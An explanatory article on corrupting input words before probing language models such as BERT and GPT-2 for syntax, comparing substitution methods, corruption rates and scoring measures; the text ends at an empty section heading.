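# Corrupting input tokens before probing: testing whether language-model representations depend on context

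## What a syntactic probe reads, and why its score is ambiguous

Corrupting input tokens before probing tests what a language model's internal vectors hold about the grammar of a sentence. An experimenter replaces some of the words, runs the altered text through the model, and checks whether a probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can still recover the sentence's syntax from the vectors. For example, in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced seven of the eleven words in "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" to get "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group." The result is nonsense, but each substitute fills the same grammatical role elsewhere in their corpus, so the original syntax tree should still fit. Comparing the probe's output on the two versions gives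 evidence about whether the model derived the tree from the sentence as a whole or the probe assembled it from each word's usual grammatical role.

### How other words get into a word's vector

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has 768 entries in the model BERT-base and 4,096 in the larger GPT-J-6B. BERT and GPT-2 then add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. The result is called the embedding layer, or layer 0. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, provided it is in the same position. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, use layer 0 as a baseline because each vector encodes only a word and its position, and nothing about the rest of the sentence. GPT-J's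 layer 0 doesn't encode position either, because that model adds word order in a later step.

A stack of layers then revises the vectors, twelve layers in BERT-base and 28 in GPT-J. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe the process as a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds something. With a rescaling step left out, a BERT layer changes the vector x of token i in two moves:

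xᵢ ← xᵢ + A(x₁, …, xₙ)ᵢ

xᵢ ← xᵢ + F(xᵢ)

A stands for attention, which gives every token in the sentence a weight and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to token i. F is a small network that processes each token separately, so other words can affect a word's vector only through attention. A token's representation at a given layer is its vector at that layer. Contextual information is whatever the representation carries because of the other words in the input. A lexical cue comes from the word itself, such as the fact that "the" is almost always a determiner.

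BERT is a masked model, trained to fill in hidden words, and it attends to the words on both sides of a position. GPT-2 is an autoregressive model, trained to predict the next word, and at position i it attends only to x₁ to xᵢ. In "I prefer the morning flight", GPT-2's representation of "flight" can contain information about "prefer", but not the other way around, because "flight" comes later. A probe that compares the two words therefore has to find the link between them in the representation of "flight".

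### Two kinds of syntax tree

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, analyse the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" in both of the usual ways, one of which is a dependency tree. A dependency tree links words directly. Each link runs from a head, the central word, to a dependent that modifies or completes it, and has a label such as subject or object. Here "prefer" is the root, the one word without a head, and "I" and "flight" depend on it. "The", "morning" and "Denver" depend on "flight", and "through" depends on "Denver". Every word except the root has exactly one head, so the seven words give six links.

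A phrase-structure tree groups words into nested, labelled phrases. In simplified form, with S for sentence and NP, VP and PP for noun, verb and prepositional phrase, the same sentence comes out as:

(S (NP I) (VP prefer (NP the morning flight (PP through (NP Denver)))))

The two formats overlap but are not interchangeable. In the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-parsed English text, Arps and colleagues found that 97% of the word groups implied by the dependency trees also occur in the phrase-structure trees, but only 54% of the phrase-structure groups occur in the dependency trees. For instance, "prefer the morning flight through Denver" is a verb phrase, but it does not consist of a word and all its dependents, because the subject also depends on "prefer".

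### The structural probe

Most dependency probing goes back to *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019). The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Prefer" and "flight" are at distance 1, and "I" and "Denver" are at distance 3. Hewitt and Manning start from the observation that these distances fully determine the tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are its links.

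The structural probe is a single matrix B that maps representations into another space, usually a smaller one. For two words with representations hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

that is, the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after the map. Training adjusts B so that these numbers come as close as possible to the true tree distances d(i, j), by minimising

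Σ over sentences s of (1/|s|²) · Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Dividing by the squared sentence length |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating. The language model stays frozen. When the model splits a word into pieces, the experimenter averages the pieces' vectors.

Given a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance between every pair of words. A standard algorithm turns these distances into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total distance. It links the closest pair first, then the next closest, skipping any pair that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. For example, if the predicted distances are 0.9 between "prefer" and "flight", 1.1 between "I" and "prefer", and 2.3 between "I" and "flight", the algorithm keeps the first two links and skips the third.

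The links in such a tree have no directions or labels. To get the directions, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe on each word's depth below the root, since the deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent. They also found that mapping into 64 or 128 dimensions worked as well as mapping into more. The method is still in use. Vigneaux and colleagues applied it to five models, mapping into 64 dimensions, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the same protocol.

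### Counting what the probe got right

The scores differ in how much of the tree they cover. Suppose a probe predicts heads and labels, and its output for the Denver sentence is the right-hand column below.

| Word | Correct head and label | Predicted head and label |
|---|---|---|
| I | prefer, subject | prefer, subject |
| the | flight, determiner | flight, determiner |
| morning | flight, compound | flight, adjective |
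| flight | prefer, object | prefer, object |
| through | Denver, case marker | flight, modifier |
| Denver | flight, modifier | through, object |

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct links found, regardless of direction. The probe finds five of the six, including the one between "through" and "Denver", so UUAS is 83%. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) also requires the right head. The probe wrongly makes "through" the head of "Denver", so only four of the six words count, and UAS is 67%. The labelled attachment score (LAS) requires the right label too, and because the probe mislabels "morning", LAS is 50%. Whether a preposition or its noun is the head is partly a matter of convention, which Hewitt and Manning give as one reason in favour of probing for distance.

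Scoring conventions differ in details such as whether to count the root. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) exclude the root and punctuation from UUAS, but the probe they score by UAS must also choose the root. If the table counted a correctly chosen root, UAS would be five of seven and LAS four of seven.

The usual measure for phrase-structure trees is the labelled F1 score. A predicted phrase counts as correct if the reference tree has a phrase with the same label over the same words. In *jp-evalb*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace this standard rule to the evaluation program evalb. The bracketed tree above has six phrases. Suppose a probe proposes five, all with sensible labels: the whole sentence, "I", the verb phrase, "the morning flight" and "Denver". All but "the morning flight" match, because the noun phrase in the reference tree continues to "Denver".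 Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.73.

### Where a high score can come from

Hewitt and Manning compared trained models with several sources that should not contain a parse. The scores from these sources on the Penn Treebank show how well a probe can do with little information. ELMo, in the table, is an older language model built on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time.

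| Source of the tree | What it makes available | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word-only vectors | Each word by itself, without position | 26.8 |
| A chain linking each word to the next | Word order alone | 48.9 |
| Word-only vectors averaged over the sentence, with less weight for distant words | Words and rough proximity | 51.7 |
| Word-only vectors passed through a recurrent layer with random weights | Words mixed by an untrained network | 59.8 |
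| ELMo, layer 1 | Trained contextual processing | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | Trained contextual processing | 82.5 |

A rule that ignores the words gets almost half of the links right, and a probe on an untrained network gets nearly 60%. So at most about 23 points of BERT's 82.5, the margin over the untrained network, need explaining. Training on text certainly matters for those points, but the model could have learned several different things from it.

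Word position is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes are more likely to link words that are closer together. In simple sentences where adverbs separate the subject from its verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vigneaux and colleagues saw the same decline with distance in all five of their models. But the probe does more than apply a distance rule, since Diego-Simón and colleagues also report that it recovers links far more accurately than the word-order baseline does.

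Word identity is harder to separate from grammar because many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability*. A probe that identifies the word can then name its category even if the model does not represent categories at all. Something similar may happen with trees. When Vigneaux and colleagues scored each type of dependency separately, set phrases and passive auxiliaries scored near the top, and adverbial clauses ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") near the bottom. Relations with more varied head words scored worse, even after accounting for distance. Together, the average distance, its spread and the variety of heads accounted for 74% of the variation in scores across 42 relations. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the particular words involved and not on abstract syntax.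 Their evidence is a correlation over a few dozen relations, so it makes reliance on words likely but does not measure how much that reliance contributes to any one score.

Shen and colleagues reversed the direction of probing by predicting BERT's representations from known features of the words. They then measured how much the prediction worsened when they dropped a group of features. Dropping the syntactic features made it worse even when they kept the word vectors, so word identity alone cannot explain the representations. However, their syntactic features include word position and sentence length, which may account for some of the drop.

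Plausibility can also identify a verb's subject without syntax. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, gives the example of dogs playing in the neighborhood park, followed by a choice between "barks" and "bark". Parks do not bark, so a reader can tell that the dogs are the subject without parsing the sentence. Attention may well have carried "dogs" into the representation of "bark", which would make this information contextual, but it is still knowledge about dogs and parks rather than syntax. Showing that a representation depends on context is therefore a weaker result than showing that it encodes syntax.

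Most probing work aims to show that a probe's score reflects structure computed from the sentence, and some sentences do require such structure. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "store" is right next to "was", and stores do run out of food, so both position and plausibility allow the wrong link. In the correct tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four. A corpus average like UUAS mixes the few sentences of this kind with many more in which position and plausibility agree with the correct tree.

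UUAS is also a lenient measure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some of these are much more common than others. With directions and 36 labels, there are just over a billion. A probe may also memorise its training words, which researchers check for with a control score called selectivity.

A probe score also does not measure how well the model handles grammar in use. Agarwal and colleagues probed 32 models and tested whether each gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than matched ungrammatical ones. Across the full test set, structural-probe scores did not significantly predict the models' accuracy (p = 0.117).

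### Sentences that are grammatical and mean nothing

In 1957 Noam Chomsky offered "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, similarly separated grammar from meaning to test neural language models. They took real sentences from treebanks in four languages and replaced every content word with a random one that had the same part of speech and inflection, leaving function words such as "the" and "for" unchanged. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Grammatical but meaningless sentences like this, made of real words, are called nonce sentences.

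The test measured how often a model gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one, with at least three words between that form and the word it agrees with. The accuracy of recurrent networks fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on nonce sentences in Italian, and from 81.0% to 74.1% in English. An English model built on counts of five-word sequences fell from 63.4% to 43.4%, which is about the accuracy of always choosing the more frequent form. The English figures are rough because the set had only 41 original sentences, but in all four languages the networks lost accuracy on nonce sentences and stayed well above the counting model. Meaning and familiar word sequences had helped the networks, but they kept most of their accuracy without them.

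Gulordava and colleagues tested which words a model predicts, without using a probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell objected in 2021 that work on syntactic probes had mostly skipped this precaution and scored probes on ordinary text. They ran probes on sentences filled with pseudowords, which are invented words that look like English but mean nothing. In 2022, Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of each text with real words instead.

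## Deciding which words to corrupt, how many, and what each outcome would mean

Researchers running a corruption experiment first decide which words to replace and what share of them. These decisions determine what a change in the probe's score can mean. A lower score is evidence that the probe depended on the rest of the sentence if the surrounding words were replaced, or on the probed word itself if that word was replaced.

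The choice matters because a representation mixes the two. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the mixture in six language models, using words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged the representations of each word in each class, and split the average M for word i in class c into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

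Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what "walk" keeps in both classes, β(c) is what all the verbs have in common, and γ(i, c) is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. Across the six models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between individual tokens, the class for 1% to 3%, and the combination of word and class for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% was specific to the token's context. An experimenter who replaces a word and its surroundings together changes both large components and cannot tell which one the probe used.

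A probe can still use a small component of a representation. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell the noun uses of a word from its verb uses. In Pythia 1.4B, the probe was right 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models also encode grammatical class in a form that differs from word to word. The effects of changing a word and of changing its neighbours therefore need not add up to the effect of changing both.

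### Four designs

The probed word is the one whose representation the probe receives, and its neighbours are all the other words in the input. A structural probe compares two words, so both count as probed words. The corruption share, p, is the fraction of words the experimenter replaces. The table assumes that the probe stays the same and that its output is scored against the original labels or tree.

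| Design | If the score falls | If the score is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed neighbours:** keep the probed word and give it neighbours that no longer point to the answer | The probe relied on contextual information | The word itself is enough |
| **Changed word:** replace the probed word and keep its neighbours | The probe relied on lexical cues | The neighbours are enough |
| **Same-class replacement:** replace a share p of all words with words of the same syntactic class | The probe relied on particular words or plausible combinations, or some new sentences are ungrammatical | The probe can do without the particular words, but may still use the usual role of each substitute |
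| **Arbitrary replacement:** replace a share p of all words with any words at all | Lexical cues, context or both are gone, or the original tree no longer fits | The probe relies on position or on the words that remain |

All four designs preserve word order, so position can explain part of any stable score. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell included two baselines that don't use word identity, so replacing words cannot change their scores. One is the word-order chain, and the other looks up the most frequent links in training sentences of the same length. The bias toward nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found in trained probes would also persist under any replacement that preserves word positions.

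### One fall, two readings

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) contrasts "love is blind", where "love" is the subject, with "greed can blind love", where it is the object. The word alone does not show which role it has. Suppose a probe labels such nouns correctly. If its accuracy drops by ten points when the experimenter replaces "is blind" and similar neighbours with uninformative words, those ten points came from the neighbours. If the experimenter instead keeps "is blind" and hides "love", a ten-point drop means the points came from the word itself.

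In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report results from probing BERT-base both with each word visible and with that word replaced by BERT's `[MASK]` token.

| Property | Word visible | Word hidden | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 78.3% | 13.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 84.4% | 31.8% |
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
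| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 85.5% | 59.3% |

Hiding the word lowered probing accuracy by eleven points for fine-grained part of speech but did not lower it for the start of a phrase. For every property, the neighbouring words alone supported most of the accuracy. But Elazar and colleagues repeated the probing on the hidden words, so the figures show what a probe can learn from the neighbours, not what the original probe used. They also warn against comparing experiments across the two settings, because the number of dimensions they removed from the representations is a confounder. They removed those dimensions in a later step, so the confounder does not affect these accuracies.

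When a word and its neighbours carry the same information, a stable score is weaker evidence that the probe ignored whichever was corrupted. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) points out that "chopped", "chef" and "onion" leave little doubt about who did the chopping, whatever the order. A probe might then lose either source of information and still give the right answer. If the score stays stable when the word and its neighbours are changed separately, the likely explanation is redundancy, and the result does not show that the probe used neither.

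One way around this is to make the word and its context point to different answers. Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects to get sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The onion is now the subject, so the labels have to change too. A fall in accuracy would suggest dependence on context if the labels had stayed the same, but here it means the probe is following the word rather than the sentence. Probes on BERT's early layers mostly followed the word, while those on later layers mostly followed the sentence. Average accuracy on ordinary text had hidden this difference because most nouns there appear in their expected roles.

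Changing the neighbours also provides two checks. Replacing them should leave the score unchanged at layer 0, and at every layer of GPT-2 if the experimenter replaces only words after the probed one. If the score does change, a likely cause is that the substitutes split into a different number of tokens and shifted the probed word's position. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Perturbations Propagate* that swapping one token for another preserves the token count, but swapping whole words may not.

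The experimenter has to replace words in the text, before the model processes it. Replacing only the vector the model has computed for a word could leave traces of that word in the other vectors. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) examines how much can be recovered about the other words of a sentence from a single vector, for example about "lawyer" from the vector for "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge".

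### What same-class replacement can rule out

In the example from Arps and colleagues, "the Dutch publishing group" became "a Dutch snaking group". No model is likely to have learned that snaking and groups go together, so if the probe still finds the right tree, it does not depend on such familiar combinations or on the word "publishing". Diego-Simón and colleagues give some reason to expect this result, since they found that the predictability of a word in ordinary text made little difference to whether the probe recovered its links. They infer that nonsense should impair probes less than long or deeply embedded dependencies do. However, their evidence comes from real sentences, where even a surprising word makes sense, unlike "snaking" here.

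The result does not show that the model derived the tree from context. "Snaking" can modify a noun just as "publishing" can, and "a" and "the" are both determiners. A probe that used only each word's usual role would therefore produce almost the same tree before and after the corruption.

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words in five languages with others that occur in the same syntactic context. They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using the middle layers of a multilingual BERT and its context-free embedding layer. The English results were as follows.

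| Measure | Vectors | Original sentences | Nonce sentences | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dependency label | Embedding layer | 65.4% | 63.8% | 1.6 |
| Correct dependency label | Middle layers | 87.1% | 84.8% | 2.3 |
| LAS | Embedding layer | 33.7% | 30.5% | 3.2 |
| LAS | Middle layers | 67.9% | 63.8% | 4.1 |

The probe without context was slightly more stable than the probe with it. According to the paper, this is because replacing words changes which words occur together but preserves the roles each word usually has, such as subject. The probe without context also started from a lower score, so it had less room to fall.

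The middle layers scored 34.2 LAS points above the embedding layer on the original sentences and 33.3 points above it on the nonce sentences. This gap is the evidence for context, and it shows that contextual processing helped almost as much when the sentences made no sense. The fall of 4.1 points alone would not have shown this, because a context-free probe falls by about the same amount. Same-class replacement therefore needs a layer 0 probe scored on the same corrupted sentences.

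A drop in probe performance when words are replaced with others of the same class also has several possible causes. In their 2022 experiments, Arps and colleagues considered that the probe may still rely on meaning, or that the replacements may have made the sentences ungrammatical. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the problem may be with the probe, which was trained on ordinary text, rather than the language model. Ungrammatical sentences are less of a problem when the substitutes closely match the original words.

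### Arbitrary words and the missing answer key

Arbitrary replacement removes the cue that same-class replacement leaves in place. Chan and colleagues used a simple version of it to study how models respond to damaged text. They replaced each token, with a probability of 5%, 30% or 50%, with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They did not probe for syntax, but they did measure how badly GPT-2 predicted the damaged text, using the average negative log-likelihood per token. This was 3.9 for clean text. At the 30% setting, it rose to 5.4 when they replaced words with synonyms and to 8.6 when they used random tokens.

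Corrupting words can also make it unclear what a syntactic probe should find. If we replace "prefer" with "although" in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", the new word cannot take the subject and object that "prefer" had, so no tree is clearly correct for the new string.

Sometimes the new string has a correct tree that differs from the original one. If "and" replaces "prefer", the result is "I and the morning flight through Denver", a grammatical phrase. In a common dependency format, "I" becomes the root, "flight" depends on "I", and "and" depends on "flight". A probe that parsed this phrase perfectly would still score only 83% UUAS and 67% UAS against the original tree, because the two trees share only five of six links and four of six heads.

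Even without this problem, arbitrary replacement takes away too much at once. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, separate the losses with four kinds of input:

| | Sentence structure | No sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real words** | Natural sentences | Word lists |
| **Invented words** | Nonsense sentences | Lists of invented words |

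Researchers measured how similarly different models represent the same inputs and found that disrupting either word meaning or sentence structure reduced the similarity. Testing all four combinations of intact and disrupted meaning and structure lets an experimenter estimate each effect separately. Arbitrary replacement damages both at once, so an experimenter cannot separate their effects by comparing only the original and corrupted inputs.

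It is still useful for questions that do not need a correct tree. An experimenter can check whether the probe's output changes at all, or replace every word to measure how much of the original tree the probe recovers from only the sentence's length and order. If the probe does nearly as well with every word replaced as on real text, its original score was weak evidence about the representations.

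### How many words to replace

Suppose the experimenter replaces each word independently with probability p. Each word then stays unchanged with probability 1 − p, and both words in a link stay unchanged with probability (1 − p)². The four nearest neighbours of the probed word, two on each side, all stay unchanged with probability (1 − p)⁴.

| What has to survive | p = 1/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
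| One given word | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Both ends of a link | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| Two neighbours on each side | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Those four neighbours and the word itself | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

The example sentence about Mr. Vinken is close to this. The sentence's dependency tree has ten links if "N.V." is the head of the company's name. Arps and colleagues replaced four of the eleven words in their one-third version, which left both words intact in three links. In the two-thirds version they replaced seven, which left only the link between "Dutch" and "group" intact.

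Corrupting a small share of words is therefore a weak test. At p = 5%, about 90% of links keep both words, so a probe that had memorised which pairs of words go together could still use that knowledge for most links, and its average score would barely change. When two thirds of words are corrupted, only one link in nine keeps both words, so surviving pairs can't easily explain a stable score.

A made-up probe shows the size of the effect. Let it start at 82.5% UUAS, the score Hewitt and Manning reported for BERT-large, and fall back to the 48.9% of their word-order chain wherever it loses the words it needs. If it needs both ends of each link, its expected score is

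48.9 + 33.6 × (1 − p)²

This gives 79.2% at p = 5%, 63.8% at one third and 52.6% at two thirds. A probe that needs all four nearby neighbours would fall to 55.5% at one third and 49.3% at two thirds. Corrupting two thirds of the words is better for showing that a probe depends on original words at all. Corrupting one third is better for telling these two probes apart, because at two thirds both are close to the floor.

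Testing only one share of corrupted words can leave two different explanations equally plausible. Suppose the score falls 11.2 points to 71.3% when a third of the words are corrupted. The probe may depend on one particular word for each link, in which case it would lose a third of its 33.6-point advantage. Or it may depend on both ends of the link for 60% of that advantage, and on no particular words for the rest. Both explanations predict 71.3% at one third, but at two thirds the first predicts 60.1% and the second 64.6%. Real probes will not follow these formulas exactly, but the scores at several shares still rule out explanations that one score would allow.

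Averages also hide which links were damaged. If the experimenter records every replaced position, the links fall into three groups:

| Share replaced | Both words kept | One word kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| One half | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two thirds | 11% | 44% | 44% |

Links that keep both words while the words around them change closely resemble the changed-neighbours design. But with same-class substitutes, the new neighbours still signal their usual roles, so a stable score for these links does not show that the probe doesn't need context.

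The calculation treats all neighbours as equally important, which they probably are not. In a test of whether BERT prefers the correct singular or plural verb, *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) replaced words one position at a time. Replacing words close to the verb generally lowered accuracy more than replacing distant ones. The test measured BERT's predictions rather than a probe's, but it is still a reason to record how far each replaced word is from the probed one.

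The independence assumption is easier to check. Some experimenters fix the number of replacements instead of replacing each word independently. Chan and colleagues do this in one of their comparisons, selecting pN positions, rounded down. For eleven words and a share of two thirds, that gives seven replacements, and a link keeps both words with probability (4 × 3)/(11 × 10), or 10.9%, a negligible difference from the 11.1% under independence. Fixing the number mainly prevents some short sentences from losing every word while others lose hardly any.

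Replacing only certain kinds of words matters much more. In the English nonce treebank, Arps and colleagues replaced only 38% of all words and punctuation marks, because they left function words alone and could not always find a substitute. They replaced 59% of the verbs and 83% to 86% of the words in each other content class. If the two replacements are independent, a link between a noun and a verb keeps both words only about 6% or 7% of the time, while a link between two function words always does. Had the replacements been spread evenly over all words, about 38% of links would have kept both. Subjects and objects are therefore more heavily corrupted in this treebank than in one with two thirds of its words replaced at random.

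## Choosing the substitute words

After choosing what share of words to replace, the experimenter must choose the substitutes. Each kind of substitute keeps some properties of the original word and removes others, so a stable score can rule out dependence only on the removed properties.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it removes or puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any word from the vocabulary | Position | Class, inflection and meaning, and often the tree |
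| A mask symbol | Position | Everything about the word except what its neighbours reveal |
| A word with the same part of speech and inflection | Class, number, tense | Meaning, and which objects the word allows |
| A word from the same dependency context | Class and usual role | Meaning, and details that the tree labels leave out |
| A pseudoword with a regular ending | Inflection, if the model picks up the ending | Meaning and usual role |
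| A synonym | Most of the meaning, usually the class | The exact word, and sometimes the intended sense |

### Synonyms, random words and blanks

Synonyms change a sentence least. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each sentence, they generated several versions with up to three new words, ran an automatic parser on all of them, and picked a version with many changed words and a parse close to the original. In six collections of English text, these substitutes left the parser's trees almost unchanged on average, while random vocabulary words and words proposed by GPT-2 altered them noticeably. For example, GPT-2's substitutes turned "Can't anyone help you?" into "Can't anyone else you know".

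WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a substitute can have the wrong sense, as when "A windpipe cell already knows it's a windpipe cell" became "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle". Most of the meaning usually survives, though, so a stable score on such sentences doesn't show that a probe can work without meaning.

Checking substitutes with a parser can also be unreliable. In *Jabberwocky Parsing*, Kasai and Frank found that a state-of-the-art dependency parser did much worse when they swapped or blanked out words. If a parser assigns a new tree to a nonsense sentence, that may be a parser error rather than a sign that the substitutes changed the syntax.

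The blanks in that experiment are the closest parallel to mask symbols. Kasai and Frank replaced a word's vector with zeros but still gave the parser its part-of-speech tag, which also marks features such as number and tense. BERT gets no tag with its `[MASK]` token, so masking hides class and inflection as well as meaning. Kasai and Frank used blanks because a substitute word, even one with the same tag, may have requirements that its new sentence doesn't meet. However, they point out that the remaining information may fit several parse trees equally well, so there may be no single correct answer to score against. They therefore trained a second parser on tags alone, to see what score a parser could achieve without the words.

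### Words with the same part of speech

Gulordava and colleagues matched substitutes to the original words by class and inflection. Because forms like "walks" can be a plural noun or a singular verb, they excluded any form that appeared as another part of speech more than 10% of the time. They did not check which objects a verb allows, so "It presents the case" became "It stays the shuttle", although "stay" doesn't normally take an object.

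A recent version of this method needs no treebank. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how much language models rely on familiar word combinations when they learn to predict text. They tagged web text automatically and grouped its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by detailed tag, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs. They then shuffled each group, replaced every content word with a different word from the same group, and kept the original capitalisation. Because the new words come from the same batch of text, the vocabulary stays about the same.

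Matching the tags guarantees that a past-tense verb replaces a past-tense verb, if the tagger is right. It does not guarantee a well-formed sentence, although Mita and colleagues write that it does. "Slept" and "devoured" have the same tag, so "The child slept" can become "The child devoured", which lacks an object. The procedure also doesn't change articles, so "an hour" can become "an week".

### Words from the same dependency context

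In their 2022 experiments on the Penn Treebank, Arps and colleagues also matched each word's place in the tree:

1. For every word in the parsed corpus, record its part of speech, its relation to its head, and the relations of its dependents to it.
2. Replace a third or two thirds of the words in the text with others that occur elsewhere in the same context.

In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", a substitute for "prefer" must be a verb that also appears in the corpus as a root with only a subject and an object. "Sleep" would rarely qualify, so this requirement prevents most errors like "stays the shuttle".

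The procedure also replaces function words, sometimes with odd results. In one sentence about Pierre Vinken, "will join the board" became "ca succeed either board". The "ca" probably comes from "can't", which the treebank splits into "ca" and "n't". It fits where an auxiliary verb would go, but it never appears on its own in English.

For the multilingual nonce treebanks, Arps and colleagues tightened the procedure and called it SPUD, for Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks in many languages that share one annotation scheme. SPUD works as follows:

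1. Select only nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs for replacement.
2. Record the same three-part context as before, but for each dictionary form, so that "grow", "grows" and "grew" share their contexts.
3. For each selected word, draw a random dictionary form that occurs in the same context.
4. Look up the inflected form that matches the original's number, tense and other features.
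5. Apply repairs for the particular language.

For English, the last step chooses "a" or "an" to match the first sound of the next word. For French, it chooses between "le" or "la" and "l'" in the same way. It also keeps French adjectives on the correct side of the noun, because some normally precede it and most follow it. A German adjective can only replace another with the same ending. Native speakers reviewed at least 100 sentence pairs in each language, and Arps and colleagues revised the rules over two or three rounds.

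Looking up inflected forms produces some words that hardly anyone would use. For example, "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". In Russian, the tree labels show that a verb has an object but not which case the object needs, so a substituted verb may end up with an object in the wrong case. Arps and colleagues left this error in because probes still scored well on the Russian data. This justification is weak because the scores might have been higher without the error.

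When Arps and colleagues matched substitutes by part of speech but not by dependency relation, keeping the language-specific rules, LAS on the nonce sentences fell by another 4.6 points in English and 1.2 in German. Some of the drop that researchers attribute to missing meaning may therefore come from less closely matched substitutes.

### Pseudowords with regular endings

Real substitutes bring their usual roles with them. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell avoided this by using invented words:

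1. Start from the ARC Nonword Database, which holds 358,534 one-syllable English pseudowords, and take a subset that an earlier researcher had checked by hand for plausibility.
2. Add regular English endings with hand-written rules. This gave 1,361 word types, or 2,377 forms when a word counts once for each detailed tag it can have.
3. Go through the test sentences of an English treebank and replace a word at random whenever a pseudoword with the same detailed tag is available.

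The tags distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns and comparative from superlative adjectives.

A pseudoword has no usual grammatical role, so it can make the syntax tree ambiguous. The invented string "the plask drenes" could be a noun phrase followed by a verb, like "the dog barks", or a single noun phrase, like "the dog biscuits". We can tell the real phrases apart because we know how "barks" and "biscuits" are usually used, but only the rest of the sentence can show which reading of the pseudowords is intended. A probe that chooses the other reading loses points even though its answer is reasonable.

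Pseudowords are also scarce. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few to train probes on sentences containing them, so they used pseudowords only for testing.

### One sentence under each method

The table compares the methods' outputs, before any repair, on the invented example "An engineer repairs the old clocks". Each method replaces all four content words.

| Method | Result | "a" or "an" | Verb and object | Agreement |
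|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech only | An rivers sleeps the bitter justice | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Same part of speech and inflection | An teacher sleeps the bitter rivers | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Same dependency context and inflection | An teacher devours the bitter rivers | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Pseudowords with regular endings | An plask drenes the smoy gloaks | Wrong | Unknown | Correct |

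SPUD's English rule would turn the third result into "A teacher devours the bitter rivers", which is grammatical. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not describe a similar repair for pseudowords.

These errors differ in how much they damage the experiment. "An teacher" is wrong, but the article clearly belongs to "teacher", so the original tree still fits. A verb with the wrong object is a harder case. Kasai and Frank cite earlier psychological research in which people made sense of verbs in unfamiliar patterns, so a reader may well take "the bitter rivers" as the object of "sleeps". The tree then still fits, but the language model's training data contains few sentences like this, and that alone may lower the probe's score.

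### How grammatical the results are

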